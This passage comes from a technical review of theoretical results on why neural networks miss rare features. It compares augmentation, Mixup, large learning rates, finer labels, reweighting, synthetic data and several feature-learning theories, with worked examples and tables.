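With an SNR of 0.1 and q = 3, the cutoff is about 1,000 examples. If 200 of 5,000 photographs show left-facing cows, the network would memorise those 200. Adding a mirror image of each photograph gives 5,000 cows facing each way, well above the cutoff.

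The theorem applies when one feature is common and each of the others appears in far fewer examples than the cutoff. Without augmentation, the test error has never fallen more than slightly below half the combined share of the rare features by the time the network fits all training examples with a constant margin. With augmentation, the error is close to zero when the network reaches the same point on the augmented set. Shen and colleagues do not rule out that the network would learn the rare features with longer training, but they expect the gradients to stay small after this point. Their assumptions are also demanding. In their example, the number of training examples n equals d^0.33, where d is the dimension, so 2,000 examples would require a dimension of about 10 billion.

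Augmentation works here where plain copying fails because each altered example also brings new noise. In the model, the transformation rearranges the coordinates of the noise patch, which makes the new patch nearly perpendicular to the old one. This assumption favours augmentation, since a mirrored background still has the same grass, and a network that recognises textures in any position could memorise both versions at once. The method also needs a transformation that turns one feature into the other, and mirroring or cropping cannot turn a frontal lion into a side-on one.

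### Why linear models have a different cutoff

Shen and colleagues compare their network with a simple linear predictor whose weights are the average of all training patches, each multiplied by its label. Its response to the rare feature is p‖μ_r‖². The averaged noise has a length of about σ√(d/n), so it changes the response to a new noise patch by about σ²√(d/n). The predictor can use the feature if

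p > σ²√(d/n)/‖μ_r‖².

Substituting p = n_r/n and squaring both sides gives (n_r²/n)‖μ_r‖⁴ > σ⁴d, which is the count-and-share rule with its constant set to 1. The rare examples' share of the data matters for this predictor because every common example adds noise to the average but no signal along μ_r.

In the worked example, with n = 100, n_r = 5, d = 10,000 and σ = 1, the averaging predictor needs a rare feature of length 14, while the steep network with q = 3 needs a length of about 58. If a transformation could turn each feature into the other, adding the transformed copies would give 200 examples, 100 with each feature. The required length would fall to about 4 for the averaging predictor and about 22 for the steep network.

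Shen and colleagues conclude from this gap that nonlinear models need augmentation in a wider range of cases. But the steepness of the activation probably matters more than nonlinearity itself, because a plain ReLU network has the same threshold as the averaging predictor, up to a constant, when every example carries the feature. Shen and colleagues also prove a limit specific to linear models, which cannot reach a low test error if the background contains faint traces of features that point to the wrong label.

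One of their experiments tests the effect of share on a network with two convolutional layers. Each input had 15 pixels, one of which held the feature while the rest held noise. They trained one copy of the network on a balanced set, in which the feature appeared equally often at every position, and another on the same set plus extra examples that all had the feature at the third pixel. They tested both copies on balanced data. Unless the noise was very strong, the extra examples left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The count rule predicts no harm from extra examples, so this result favours a rule that includes share. With very strong noise, the balanced set was sometimes too small for the network to learn the feature at any position, and training on the larger set gave higher accuracy.

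Augmentation can also weaken a misleading feature. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs, at one height for cats and another for dogs. Shifting this row by up to two pixels in each epoch improved accuracy on clean test images, even though the row stayed in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The rest of each image was unchanged, so the benefit must have come from making the misleading row harder to learn.

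### How Mixup couples rare and common features

Mixup trains the network on blends of two examples, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, and blends their labels in the same way. It needs no transformation between features. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* that Mixup can teach a network rare features that standard training misses.

In their model, the common feature is v for one label and u for the other, and the rare features are v′ and u′. All four have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Each neuron squares its input, so its responses grow exponentially at first, as with squared ReLU. In standard training, the growth rate is proportional to p for a rare feature and to σ²d/n for an example's noise, so the noise wins if

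p < σ²d/n, or equivalently n_r·SNR² < 1.

In the theorem, the fraction of rare examples, p, is about n^(−3/4), and the squared length of the noise, σ²d, is about √n. With 10,000 training examples, this gives about 10 rare examples, a squared noise length of about 100, and an n_r·SNR² of about 0.1.

Under standard training, the network learns the common features first and then memorises the rare examples. Its responses to the rare features v′ and u′ stay at about their starting size, and its test error never falls below p/2.01, which is almost half the share of rare examples.

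Mixup changes this when it blends a common and a rare example with the same label. If their feature patches are in the same position, the blended patch is λv + (1 − λ)v′. A neuron with weights w responds to it with

λ(w·v) + (1 − λ)(w·v′),

and the gradient moves w along the blended patch in proportion to this response. The resulting change in w·v′ contains the term λ(1 − λ)(w·v), so the network's response to the common feature drives its response to the rare one. In standard training, the growth of w·v′ depends only on w·v′ itself, which starts out tiny.

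Blending examples with different labels does little to teach v′ to the wrong neurons, because the effects of the blends nearly cancel. Suppose λ is 0.7 and Mixup blends v′ from label 1 with u from label 2. The target for label 2 is 0.7 when u has the larger weight and 0.3 when v′ does. Early in training the network gives each label a probability of about 0.5, so the errors are about +0.2 and −0.2. Both blends couple u to v′ with the same strength, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so their effects cancel. When the two labels agree, the target is 1 and both errors are about +0.5, so the effects add up.

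About a fraction p of all pairs combine the right common and rare features, so w·v′ grows to roughly p times w·v, up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples, w·v′ is about a thousandth of the response to the common feature. That is still enough in this model, because the misleading traces of other features are about ten times weaker and the dimension is so high that new noise has almost no effect. The theorem requires d to be well above n⁶, or 10²⁴ for 10,000 examples. It guarantees near-zero test error at some step during training, though not necessarily at the end.

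Zou and colleagues ran a simulation with more ordinary values: 300 examples, 10% of them rare, d = 2,000 and σ = 0.15. These settings give an n_r·SNR² of about 0.3 for each rare feature. Mixup produced a much stronger response to the rare feature than standard training did. When they turned Mixup off after 10,000 of 20,000 steps, the response to the rare feature did not decrease and the response to the common one increased, as expected if Mixup helps mostly early in training.

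Their image experiments support early stopping but provide little evidence about rare features. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network had substantially higher test accuracy when Mixup stopped at iteration 125 of 200 than when it continued to the end. This accuracy covers all images, so the gain could have causes other than better learning of rare features. Zou and colleagues also tested a common explanation for why Mixup works, that it makes the network's output change linearly between examples. Blending inputs with a weight of 0.7 and labels with a weight of 0.8 breaks this linear relation, yet it improved on standard training by about as much as ordinary Mixup.

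### Large learning rates

Sometimes a network neglects a feature because a stronger one already fits most of the training examples. In lion photographs, for instance, dry grass might be a strong feature of most images, and the lion's shape a weaker feature of all of them. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem using data in which every example contains a weak feature v, and all but a small share also contain a strong feature u. The examples without u are the rare cases, which the network can classify only through v.

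Their network has m squared-ReLU neurons per label, and training minimises the squared difference between the output f and the label y. For an example with both features, each step with learning rate η multiplies a neuron's response to u by

1 + (2η‖u‖²/m)·(1 − y·f),

and its response to v by the same expression with ‖v‖² in place of ‖u‖². With a small learning rate, y·f rises smoothly to 1 through the strong feature. The last factor then becomes zero, and the response to v stays near its starting size.

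With a large learning rate, y·f overshoots 1 and keeps oscillating around it. Lu and colleagues show that the steps above and below 1 do not cancel for the weak feature. For a single training example with ‖u‖ = 2, ‖v‖ = 0.4, m = 8 and η = 1.2, y·f settles into a cycle between about 1.30 and 0.53 while the response to v is small. The two steps of each cycle multiply the strong response by 0.64 and then by 1.56, which returns it to where it began. The same steps reduce the weak response by 1.4% and then raise it by 2.2%, so it grows by about 0.8% per cycle and tenfold in roughly 600 steps.

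The main theorem extends this to many examples with noise, and shows that the network eventually gives the weak feature enough weight to classify examples without the strong one. However, it assumes, rather than proves, that the output keeps oscillating. In a simulation with 16 examples, two of which lacked the strong feature, the network learned the weak feature at a learning rate of 1.2 but not at 0.1. The theorem doesn't cover these settings, since it requires a learning rate between 0.5 and 0.8 and a weak feature at most a hundredth as long as the strong one. The effect therefore seems to occur under a wider range of conditions than the theorem covers, at least in small examples.

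Lu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got clearly better test accuracy with a learning rate of 0.75 than with 0.01. They did not measure which features the networks used.

### Finer labels

More detailed labels can also make a network learn a feature it would otherwise not learn. Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, consider two broad labels, such as cat and dog, each with k subclasses, such as breeds. Every training example contains the feature of its broad label and the feature of its subclass. Hard test examples lack the broad label's feature, as a close-up of a cat's fur might.

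If the network trains on broad labels, a subclass feature appears in only 1/k of the examples with its label, so the network's response to it grows about k times more slowly than its response to the broad feature. Once the broad feature fits the data, the gradients shrink and the subclass features remain too weak to use. Hong and colleagues prove that if k is larger than a power of log d, the error on hard examples stays above a constant even after very long training. If the network instead trains to distinguish the subclasses, both features appear in every example of a subclass and grow at similar rates. When the network returns to the broad labels, it has a low error on both easy and hard examples, provided that k is below d^0.4.

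Finer labels do not change how many examples contain each feature. If a class of 50 lion photographs contains ten poses with five photographs each, relabelling by pose raises a pose feature's share within its label from 10% to 100%, but its count is still five, so the count rule would not predict a benefit. However, that rule describes competition between a feature and noise, whereas here the network learns a common feature in the same photograph instead of the rare one.

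Relabelling may help less with the five side-on lions in the original example, because they lack the frontal feature. The network already has to fit them using either the side view or their backgrounds, and giving them their own label would make them a rare class. Hong and colleagues leave out such training examples, and acknowledge that a network might overfit them before it learns their features.

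To test how fine the labels should be, they pretrained ResNet-34 on a reduced version of iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things, and then retrained it to distinguish 11 broad groups. Pretraining on biological categories lowered the error with fewer than about 1,000 categories, but the benefit disappeared when the categories became too narrow. Random subclass labels gave the worst results, so the finer labels have to reflect visible differences. Automatically generated clusters worked better as labels when each cluster stayed within one of the 11 groups. In a separate test, a vision transformer classified ImageNet images more accurately when its pretraining labels distinguished more classes.

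### What reweighting can and cannot do

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a chosen factor, usually larger for rare examples. Resampling has a similar effect on average because it changes how often training uses each example. Both methods change the influence of rare examples relative to common ones, but not how strong the feature is relative to the noise within an example.

Obuchi and Tanaka (2024), in *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?*, describe a case in which it is best not to resample or reweight. They study a linear classifier for two classes centred at μ and −μ, and measure how closely its weights align with μ. If the noise has the same variance in both classes and the decision boundary is equally far from the two centres, weighting all examples equally gives the best alignment, however unequal the class sizes are. The result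 holds for many loss functions. They derived it with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but their numerical experiments agree with it closely.

Multiplying each example by its label gives μ plus noise, so every example is equally informative about μ, and weighting them equally gives the average with the least noise. Suppose there are 95 common and five rare examples. If each class instead receives half the total weight, the five rare examples contribute most of the noise, and the average of all 100 is only as accurate as an equal average of 19.

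The condition on the boundary is essential because rare examples help a classifier more than common ones do when it also has to learn its intercept. Obuchi and Tanaka wanted to explain why Kang and colleagues, in 2020, got the best image classifiers by training the whole network without resampling and then retraining only its last layer on balanced classes. Retraining the last layer can correct a shifted boundary, as margin rebalancing does, without making the features noisier.

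Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied how reweighting affects the speed of learning. They trained a three-layer convolutional network on four classes of MNIST handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten. With standard training, the network learned to tell the classes apart in stages. When the loss on each example was weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its class, the network learned all the distinctions at about the same time.

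| Distinction on the training set | Standard training | Reweighted training | Relative time that the theory predicts for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two common classes | step 40 | about step 70 | 1 |
| Between common and rare classes | step 150 | about step 70 | 1.3 |
| Between the two rare classes | step 183 | about step 70 | 3.2 |

To explain the stages, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace the images with vectors that training can adjust freely. In this simplified model, the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to a singular value of the label matrix, a number that measures how much of the variation in the labels comes from that distinction. When one class is R times as large as another, its corresponding singular value is √R times as large, or 3.2 times for R = 10. Weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size makes the learning times nearly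 equal. The model predicts the right order for the digits but underestimates how long the network takes to separate common from rare classes.

Reweighting does not change the model's final outputs, because the model has enough parameters to fit every label exactly, and the weighted and unweighted losses reach zero at the same outputs. Stopping early preserves the benefit of reweighting because the model by then fits the rare classes as well as the common ones, while standard training still fits them poorly. The model has no images, and so no noise patches, which means it cannot be used to tell whether the network learns the rare classes' features or memorises their examples.

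Neither paper deals with a rare feature inside a class, but the averaging predictor of Shen and colleagues gives an idea of what to expect. If the rare examples receive weight s and the others weight 1, the quantity n_r²/n in the count-and-share rule becomes

s²n_r²/(s²n_r + n − n_r).

For five rare examples out of 100, this quantity is 0.25 without reweighting and 4.75 with s = 19, which gives both groups the same total weight. It can never exceed 5, the number of rare examples. Reweighting can therefore remove the penalty for a small share, but not the limit set by the count rule. It also reduces the corresponding quantity for the common feature, from 90 to 4.75 at s = 19. Reweighting requires knowing which examples carry the rare feature, and a network that goes on to fit every example would probably lose much of the gain.

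### Synthetic examples from few originals

Synthetic data seems to get around the limited number of rare examples, because a generator can produce as many as a developer wants. One common method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), creates new examples on the line between two existing examples of the rare class. In the signal-plus-noise model, each new example contains the full feature and a blend of the noise patches from those two examples.

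The blends reuse the noise in the original examples, so including them in the average barely reduces its noise. In the worked example, adding 90 blends of the five rare examples leaves the squared length of the averaged noise at roughly 2,000, whereas 95 independent examples would reduce it to about 105. A classifier that relies on the average of the rare class therefore estimates the feature about as well as it would from the five originals alone.

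Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, prove that training on SMOTE examples as if they were real can introduce a non-negligible bias into the loss. They propose estimating this bias from the common class, where real examples are plentiful. With 50 rare and 950 common examples, a developer would generate 900 synthetic common examples from only 50 of the real ones and compare the loss on them with the loss on the other 900 real ones. Adding the difference to the loss on the synthetic rare examples corrects for the generator's errors if it distorts both classes similarly. In tests on real data, the correction helped most when the synthetic examples were noticeably distorted. It cannot supply rare examples that nobody has observed.

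Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, separate two effects of synthetic rare examples. The examples give the rare class more weight in training, and they introduce errors because the generator does not reproduce the class exactly. Ma and colleagues judge a classifier mainly by how well its scores rank rare examples above common ones, since a developer can always move the threshold afterwards.

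If the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, more weight on the rare class multiplies the odds for every input by the same constant. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so synthetic data can help only by reducing random error. For ñ synthetic examples, the bound on the loss in ranking accuracy has the form

A/√(n + ñ) + B·ε·ñ/(n + ñ),

where ε is the generator's error and A and B do not depend on the sample sizes, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding 900 synthetic examples to 50 rare and 950 common ones reduces the first term by 27%, but it also brings in 47% of the generator's error. Ma and colleagues prove that training on the original data already achieves the best possible rate in n for this kind of model.

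The generator learns from the same few originals, so its error ε falls slowly. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the data, ε is roughly n_r^(−1/k) for k input variables. With ten variables, going from 50 to 5,000 originals would reduce ε by only 37%. Photographs have thousands of variables, although they probably vary in far fewer independent ways.

The bound also indicates when synthetic examples might help. In a very flexible model with little data, A is large, so reducing random error could be worth some bias if the generator is good. Synthetic examples may help for a different reason when a model is too simple to rank all inputs correctly. Such a model will make some ranking errors, and with imbalanced data these can fall mainly on the rare class. Giving that class more weight can then improve the ranking itself, which changing the threshold cannot do. In simulations by Ma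 and colleagues, synthetic examples improved such models, but adding more did not always help more. Ordinary reweighting also changes the balance, without the generator's error, so it is probably the better option to try first.

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, apply the same separation to groups within a class, which is closer to the problem of a rare feature. They divide the data by label and by group, and measure the difference between the groups' true positive rates, the fractions of positive examples that the classifier labels correctly. They prove that, under certain conditions, making all four combinations of label and group equally large reduces this difference. Exact balance can still be a poor compromise between fairness and accuracy. For the lions, it would mean adding 40 synthetic side-on lions to five real ones. So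 they try different amounts of synthetic data for each combination and check the results on real examples held out of training.

New examples can help even if they are not fully independent. Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 sets of 50,000 images made up of originals and fixed, slightly altered copies. When at least half of the images were originals, replacing the rest with copies reduced accuracy only slightly. But those sets contained at least 25,000 different images, so the result does not show that copies can make up for having only five originals. Copies are more promising if they use information from outside the rare group, such as left-facing cows made by mirroring hundreds of right-facing ones. A generator trained on other photographs of side-on animals might help for the same reason.

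The table lists what each method changes and the evidence for it.

| Method | What it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing augmentation | Number of rare examples, with partly new noise | Theorem for steep activations and small tests by Shen and colleagues; needs a transformation between the features |
| Mixup | Speed of learning the rare feature | Theorem for very high dimension and a simulation with 300 examples by Zou and colleagues |
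| Large learning rate | Speed of learning a weak feature beside a strong one | Theorem that assumes oscillation and a simulation with 16 examples by Lu and colleagues |
| Finer labels | The feature's share within its label | Theorem without memorised noise and tests on photographs by Hong and colleagues |
| Reweighting | Speed of learning early in training; sometimes more noise in the learned direction | Digit experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis; calculation for a linear classifier by Obuchi and Tanaka |
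| Synthetic rare examples | Weight of the rare class, with little independent information | Error bounds and simulations for rare classes by Ma and colleagues |

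## What other theories of feature learning say about rare features

In the signal-plus-noise model, a network misses a rare feature because it fits the rare examples using their noise instead. This explanation assumes that every example has a label, that training reuses the same examples many times, and that each input contains noise that identifies it. Theories with other assumptions attribute the failure to other causes, such as competition from common features, too few examples for the number of input dimensions, or a penalty on large weights. They also measure rarity and strength differently, and some omit one of them.

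### Learning without labels

In contrastive learning, a network learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two altered versions of one photograph. Training makes its outputs similar for related inputs and dissimilar for unrelated ones. A developer can then train a simple classifier on these outputs. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, work out what happens to rare features during this training.

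The data follow a sparse-coding model with a dictionary of D features, which are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Every part of an input is a weighted sum of a few features plus normally distributed noise. Feature j appears with probability proportional to ε_j, so the ratio ε_min/ε_max compares the rarest feature with the most common one. The two members of a pair contain the same features, but their noise is independent.

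This independence removes the incentive to memorise. Responding to the noise in one member of a pair does not help a neuron match the other member, so the weights do not grow along the noise. Early in training, each step multiplies a neuron's response to feature j by at least about

1 − ηλ + ηC·ε_j·(log log D)/D,

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay and C is a constant. Without weight decay, by the time the response to a feature with ε = 1 has grown a hundredfold, the response to one with ε = 0.5 has grown only tenfold. With weight decay, the formula guarantees growth only for features that are frequent enough for the last term to exceed ηλ.

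Liao and colleagues consider a feature well learned when some neurons respond to it alone. They prove that the fraction of neurons specialising in any given feature is at least about D^(−(ε_max/ε_min)²), and that no neuron mixes more than about D^(1−(ε_min/ε_max)²) features. For a dictionary of 100 features, with all constants set to 1, the bounds are as follows.

| ε_min/ε_max | Neurons guaranteed to specialise in the rarest feature | Most features that one neuron mixes |
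|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 1,300 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 32 |

Real networks may do much better than these bounds. Neither bound includes the number of training examples, because the theorem assumes there are plenty of pairs. The bounds also leave out feature strength, because every feature has length 1 and the theorem fixes the noise level.

Liao and colleagues do vary the noise in their simulations, which use d = 500. They set the noise-to-signal ratio σ²d, which is the inverse square of the SNR for a feature of length 1, to values from 0.05 to 5, or SNRs from about 4.5 down to 0.45. As the rare feature became more frequent, more neurons aligned with it, and a linear predictor trained on the network's outputs made smaller errors. In one network with five common and four rare features, all seven single-feature neurons they list responded to common features.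 These results support the direction of the predicted effect but not its exponents. The SNRs are also well above the 0.1 of the worked example, so the simulations provide little evidence about rare features in strong noise.

### Pruning as a remedy

Liao and colleagues adapt an earlier pruning method that temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights while the network computes its outputs, then updates all the neurons. Neurons that specialise in a rare feature have small weights, so the method switches them off more often. This makes the network's outputs less similar for pairs that contain the rare feature, which raises the loss on those pairs, so the next update strengthens the feature. The method resembles giving rare examples more weight, but it requires no labels.

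If pruning switches off a fraction α of the neurons, it adds a term of order α/D to the rare feature's growth rate but only about α/D² to the others'. At the end of training, the response to the rare feature no longer depends on ε_min/ε_max. The proof assumes that pruning affects only neurons for the rare feature and that the responses to all other features are of similar size.

Liao and colleagues tested the method on image collections in which the largest class was up to 256 times as large as the smallest. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier and the gap in accuracy between the largest and smallest fifths of the classes.

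| Data set | Largest class / smallest class | Accuracy without pruning | With pruning | Gap without pruning | With pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 74.2% | 81.3% | 5.7 points | 5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 47.1% | 54.9% | 7.1 points | 4.4 points |
| ImageNet | 256 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 8.5 points | 7.2 points |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by seven points but the gap between common and rare classes hardly changed, so both must have gained about the same amount. Pruning probably helps there for a reason other than the one in the theorem. These experiments also involve rare classes rather than the rare features that the theorem covers.

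### Patterns with unlimited data

Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, combine a similar dictionary with labels. Each of D patterns is present or absent in an input, and the label depends on how many of k relevant patterns are present. The remaining patterns are background and act as noise. They show that the neurons' weights come to point along the sum of the relevant patterns. In a simulation with five relevant patterns out of 100, a classifier trained on the neurons' outputs was 52% accurate after one gradient step and about 100% accurate after two.

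The first step moves the weights along each relevant pattern in proportion to c, the covariance between the pattern's presence and the label. If the two labels are equally common, a pattern that appears in 2% of inputs, always with label +1, has c = 0.02. The theorem requires all relevant patterns to have the same c, so we cannot use it to compare a rare pattern with a common one. A small c does little harm because training follows the exact average gradient, as if examples were unlimited, and Shi and colleagues compensate for it by making the second layer's starting weights larger.

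In a finite training set, background patterns also correlate with the label by chance. The averaging predictor from the analysis of augmentation gives a rough idea of the effect. If each of 100 background patterns appears in half of the inputs, the predictor can use a relevant pattern only if its share exceeds about 0.25·√(100/n), where n is the number of training examples. This threshold is 11% for 500 examples and 1.1% for 50,000. The predictor could therefore use a pattern with a share of 2% in the larger set, where 1,000 examples contain it, but not in the smaller one, where ten do. The same reasoning suggests that moderate class imbalance matters less in large data sets, since a class that makes up 10% of 50,000 examples still has 5,000.

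### A critical number of examples per dimension

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study how many examples per input dimension a network needs to learn features. Each input is a list of d independent normal random numbers with variance 1. The label follows a multi-index model, which means it depends only on the input's components along a few fixed directions, and possibly on random noise. Each of these directions is a feature. The network has learned a feature if the cosine between the network's weights and that direction stays above some positive value as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion.

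Some directions are harder to learn than others, such as when the label is y = z², where z is the input's component along the hidden direction. An input and its negative then have the same label, so the average gradient does not favour either orientation. Montanari and Wang prove that gradient descent cannot learn such a direction in any fixed number of steps, however large d is.

Later progress depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes. For a single neuron it has the form

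H = (1/n)·Σ g_i·x_i·x_iᵀ,

where g_i depends on the label of example i and on the neuron's current response. A negative eigenvalue of H means that the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector. If that eigenvector points partly along the hidden direction, even a tiny response in this direction can grow exponentially.

Montanari and Wang prove that an eigenvalue of this kind separates from the others once n/d passes a critical value. For y = z² and one neuron with the smooth activation GeLU, that value is about 6.0, while the best efficient algorithm needs only 0.5. At d = 10,000, that is about 60,000 examples for the neuron and 5,000 for the algorithm. In simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000, the neuron began to succeed close to the predicted threshold. The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. A heuristic argument and the simulations support the claim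 that this eigenvalue drives learning later in training.

### Why the critical value does not apply directly to rare features

The result has no parameter for rarity, because every example's label depends on the hidden directions. It has none for signal strength either, because the inputs vary equally in all directions and the hidden directions have length 1. Replacing n with n_r, to require n_r/d above 6 for a rare feature, ignores the other examples' effect on the Hessian.

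A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the labels of only a share p of the examples depend on the rare direction. The useful curvature is then proportional to p. If all n examples have similar values of g_i, chance variation in H is about √(d/n) when n is well above d. The useful curvature stands out if p exceeds a constant times √(d/n), which is the same as

n_r²/n > constant · d.

This has the same form as the count-and-share rule when feature strength and noise scale are fixed. A feature present in 5% of examples would need 400 times as many total examples as a feature present in all of them, and 20 times as many examples that contain the feature.

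The condition changes if the network already fits the common examples. In a wide network, g_i is proportional to the slope of the loss on example i, which is then close to zero for common examples. Only the rare examples contribute much chance variation, about √(p·d/n), and the condition becomes n_r > constant · d, which has the form of the count rule. Montanari and Wang do not analyse such mixtures, so neither condition is a theorem, but the calculation suggests that the share of rare examples matters only while the common examples still influence training.

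### When rare examples contradict a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it, such as dry grass in photographs of lions. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study data in which the rare examples contradict the shortcut, such as a photograph of a lion on snow.

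Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal, which is an exclusive-or (XOR) rule. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction 1 − p of examples and has the opposite sign in the rest. All other entries are noise. Every example contains the XOR feature, but the network needs it only for the rare examples where the shortcut is wrong.

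Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a fresh batch of examples at every step, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if p is much smaller than 1/log d, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that agree with the shortcut and 0% on the rare examples that contradict it. These accuracies still hold after about as many steps as the network would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

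The network learns the shortcut first because the shortcut's weight starts growing faster. Let u be a neuron's weight along the shortcut, v the length of its weights along the XOR feature, and θ the size of its starting weights. Early in training, each step increases u by about η(u + θ) and v by at most about η(v + θ/√d), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000, the θ term is about 100 times as large for the shortcut. It is larger because the shortcut is correlated with the label by itself, whereas neither of the first two entries is. Once the shortcut fits most examples, the gradients shrink and the XOR feature grows even more slowly.

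If p does not shrink as d grows, the rare examples can eventually stop the shortcut from growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe this with an idealised model of one neuron. The shortcut settles when it contributes log((1 − p)/p) to the network's output, and the XOR feature then grows at the rate

2p(1 − p)·log((1 − p)/p).

The table applies their formula to an XOR feature that starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For a fixed batch size, the last column is proportional to the number of contradicting examples the network processes before the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut.

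| Share p | XOR growth rate | Time until XOR overtakes the shortcut | p × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 | 0.84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 571 | 0.57 |

Reducing the share a hundredfold makes learning about 31 times slower, but the network processes only about a third as many contradicting examples in that time. In this idealised model, a small share mainly delays learning. The formula leaves out sampling noise and the interaction between neurons, so its times are more useful for comparing shares than for predicting how long a real network would take.

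In simulations with d = 100 and ten neurons, the shortcut strongly suppressed the XOR feature when the share p was 0.1. At larger shares, several neurons learned the XOR feature around step 500, while other neurons retained the shortcut.

Signal strength plays no part in the theorem because all entries have the same size. The shortcut is easier to learn because it is a linear rule based on one entry, while the XOR rule combines two.

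### When rare classes merge

When several classes are rare, a network may also fail to tell them apart. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) studies this by analysing only the last layer of a deep network and replacing everything below it with one freely adjustable vector per training example. In this layer-peeled model, a "feature" is that vector, not a pattern in the input. Training chooses the feature vectors and the classifier's weights together to minimise the loss, subject to limits on their average squared length.

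If all classes are equally large, every example of a class ends up with the same feature vector, and the vectors of different classes point as far apart as possible. If some classes are larger, the weight vectors of the rare classes move closer together. At a finite ratio between the class sizes, they become identical, which Fang and colleagues call minority collapse. The network then gives all rare classes equal probabilities for any input, so it cannot tell them apart.

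They found the same transition in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. In another experiment, they kept only five or six examples in each rare class and enlarged the common classes. Test accuracy on the rare classes had fallen by the time the common classes were 1,000 times as large. The rare examples had not changed, so the added common examples must have caused the drop.

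Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derive the exact threshold for a version with penalties instead of length limits. Let each rare class have n_r examples and let n be the total. If λ is the square root of the product of the penalties on the classifier weights and the feature vectors, the rare classes merge when

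λ > √n_r/n.

A small separation between two merged classes lowers the average loss at a rate of √n_r/n and raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The threshold is where these rates are equal, so separating the classes is worthwhile only if √n_r/n is larger than λ.

With five common classes of 500 examples and five rare classes of 100, the total is 3,000 and the threshold is 10/3,000, or about 0.0033. Hong and Ling trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with these class sizes, and the rare classes merged at that value. When they fixed λ at 0.005 and enlarged the common classes, the rare classes merged at about 300 examples per common class, again as predicted. However, all classes merged at weaker penalties than the theory predicted.

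### Count, share and the missing signal strength

In Fang and colleagues' version of the last-layer model, only the relative class sizes affect the solution. In Hong and Ling's version, absolute sizes also matter. Quadrupling every class halves √n_r/n, so more data with the same mix can cause rare classes to merge if λ stays fixed. This happens because the penalty is summed over all feature vectors, while the loss is averaged.

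Hong and Ling also consider a penalty that weakens in proportion to 1/n. If the penalty starts below the threshold, the effect of imbalance fades as the data set grows, but only in proportion to 1/log n. Going from 1,000 to one million examples would roughly halve the effect.

Signal strength cannot appear in either version, because the feature vectors do not depend on the inputs. Replacing every training photograph with random pixels while keeping the labels would leave the class sizes, and therefore the solution, unchanged. Fang and colleagues note that the data enter indirectly through the limit on the length of the feature vectors. But this limit is one number for the whole data set, so it cannot make one class's feature weaker than another's. Neither version assigns a feature vector to a new input, so neither can distinguish a learned feature from memorised noise.

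Rare features within a class disappear from the model for a related reason. All examples of a class end up with the same vector, whether a lion is shown from the side or the front. The rule that determines the vectors does not depend on how the two views differ.

### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | What a feature is | What counts as learning it | Rarity | Strength | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
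| Signal-plus-noise model | A fixed vector in one patch | The response to it outweighs noise on new inputs | Number of rare examples, and in some versions their share | Length relative to the noise | The network memorises rare examples below a threshold |
| Liao and colleagues | A dictionary vector | Some neurons respond to it alone | Frequency relative to the most common feature | Fixed | Fewer neurons specialise in rare features |
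| Shi and colleagues | A pattern that is present or absent | Weights point along the sum of relevant patterns | Only through a covariance shared by all relevant patterns | Fixed | Two gradient steps find the relevant patterns |
| Montanari and Wang | A direction on which labels depend | Weights keep a positive cosine with it | Absent | Fixed | Learning of hard directions starts at a critical n/d |
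| LaBonte and Muthukumar | An XOR rule or a linear shortcut | High accuracy on the examples that need it | Share of examples that contradict the shortcut | Equal for both | The network learns the shortcut first |
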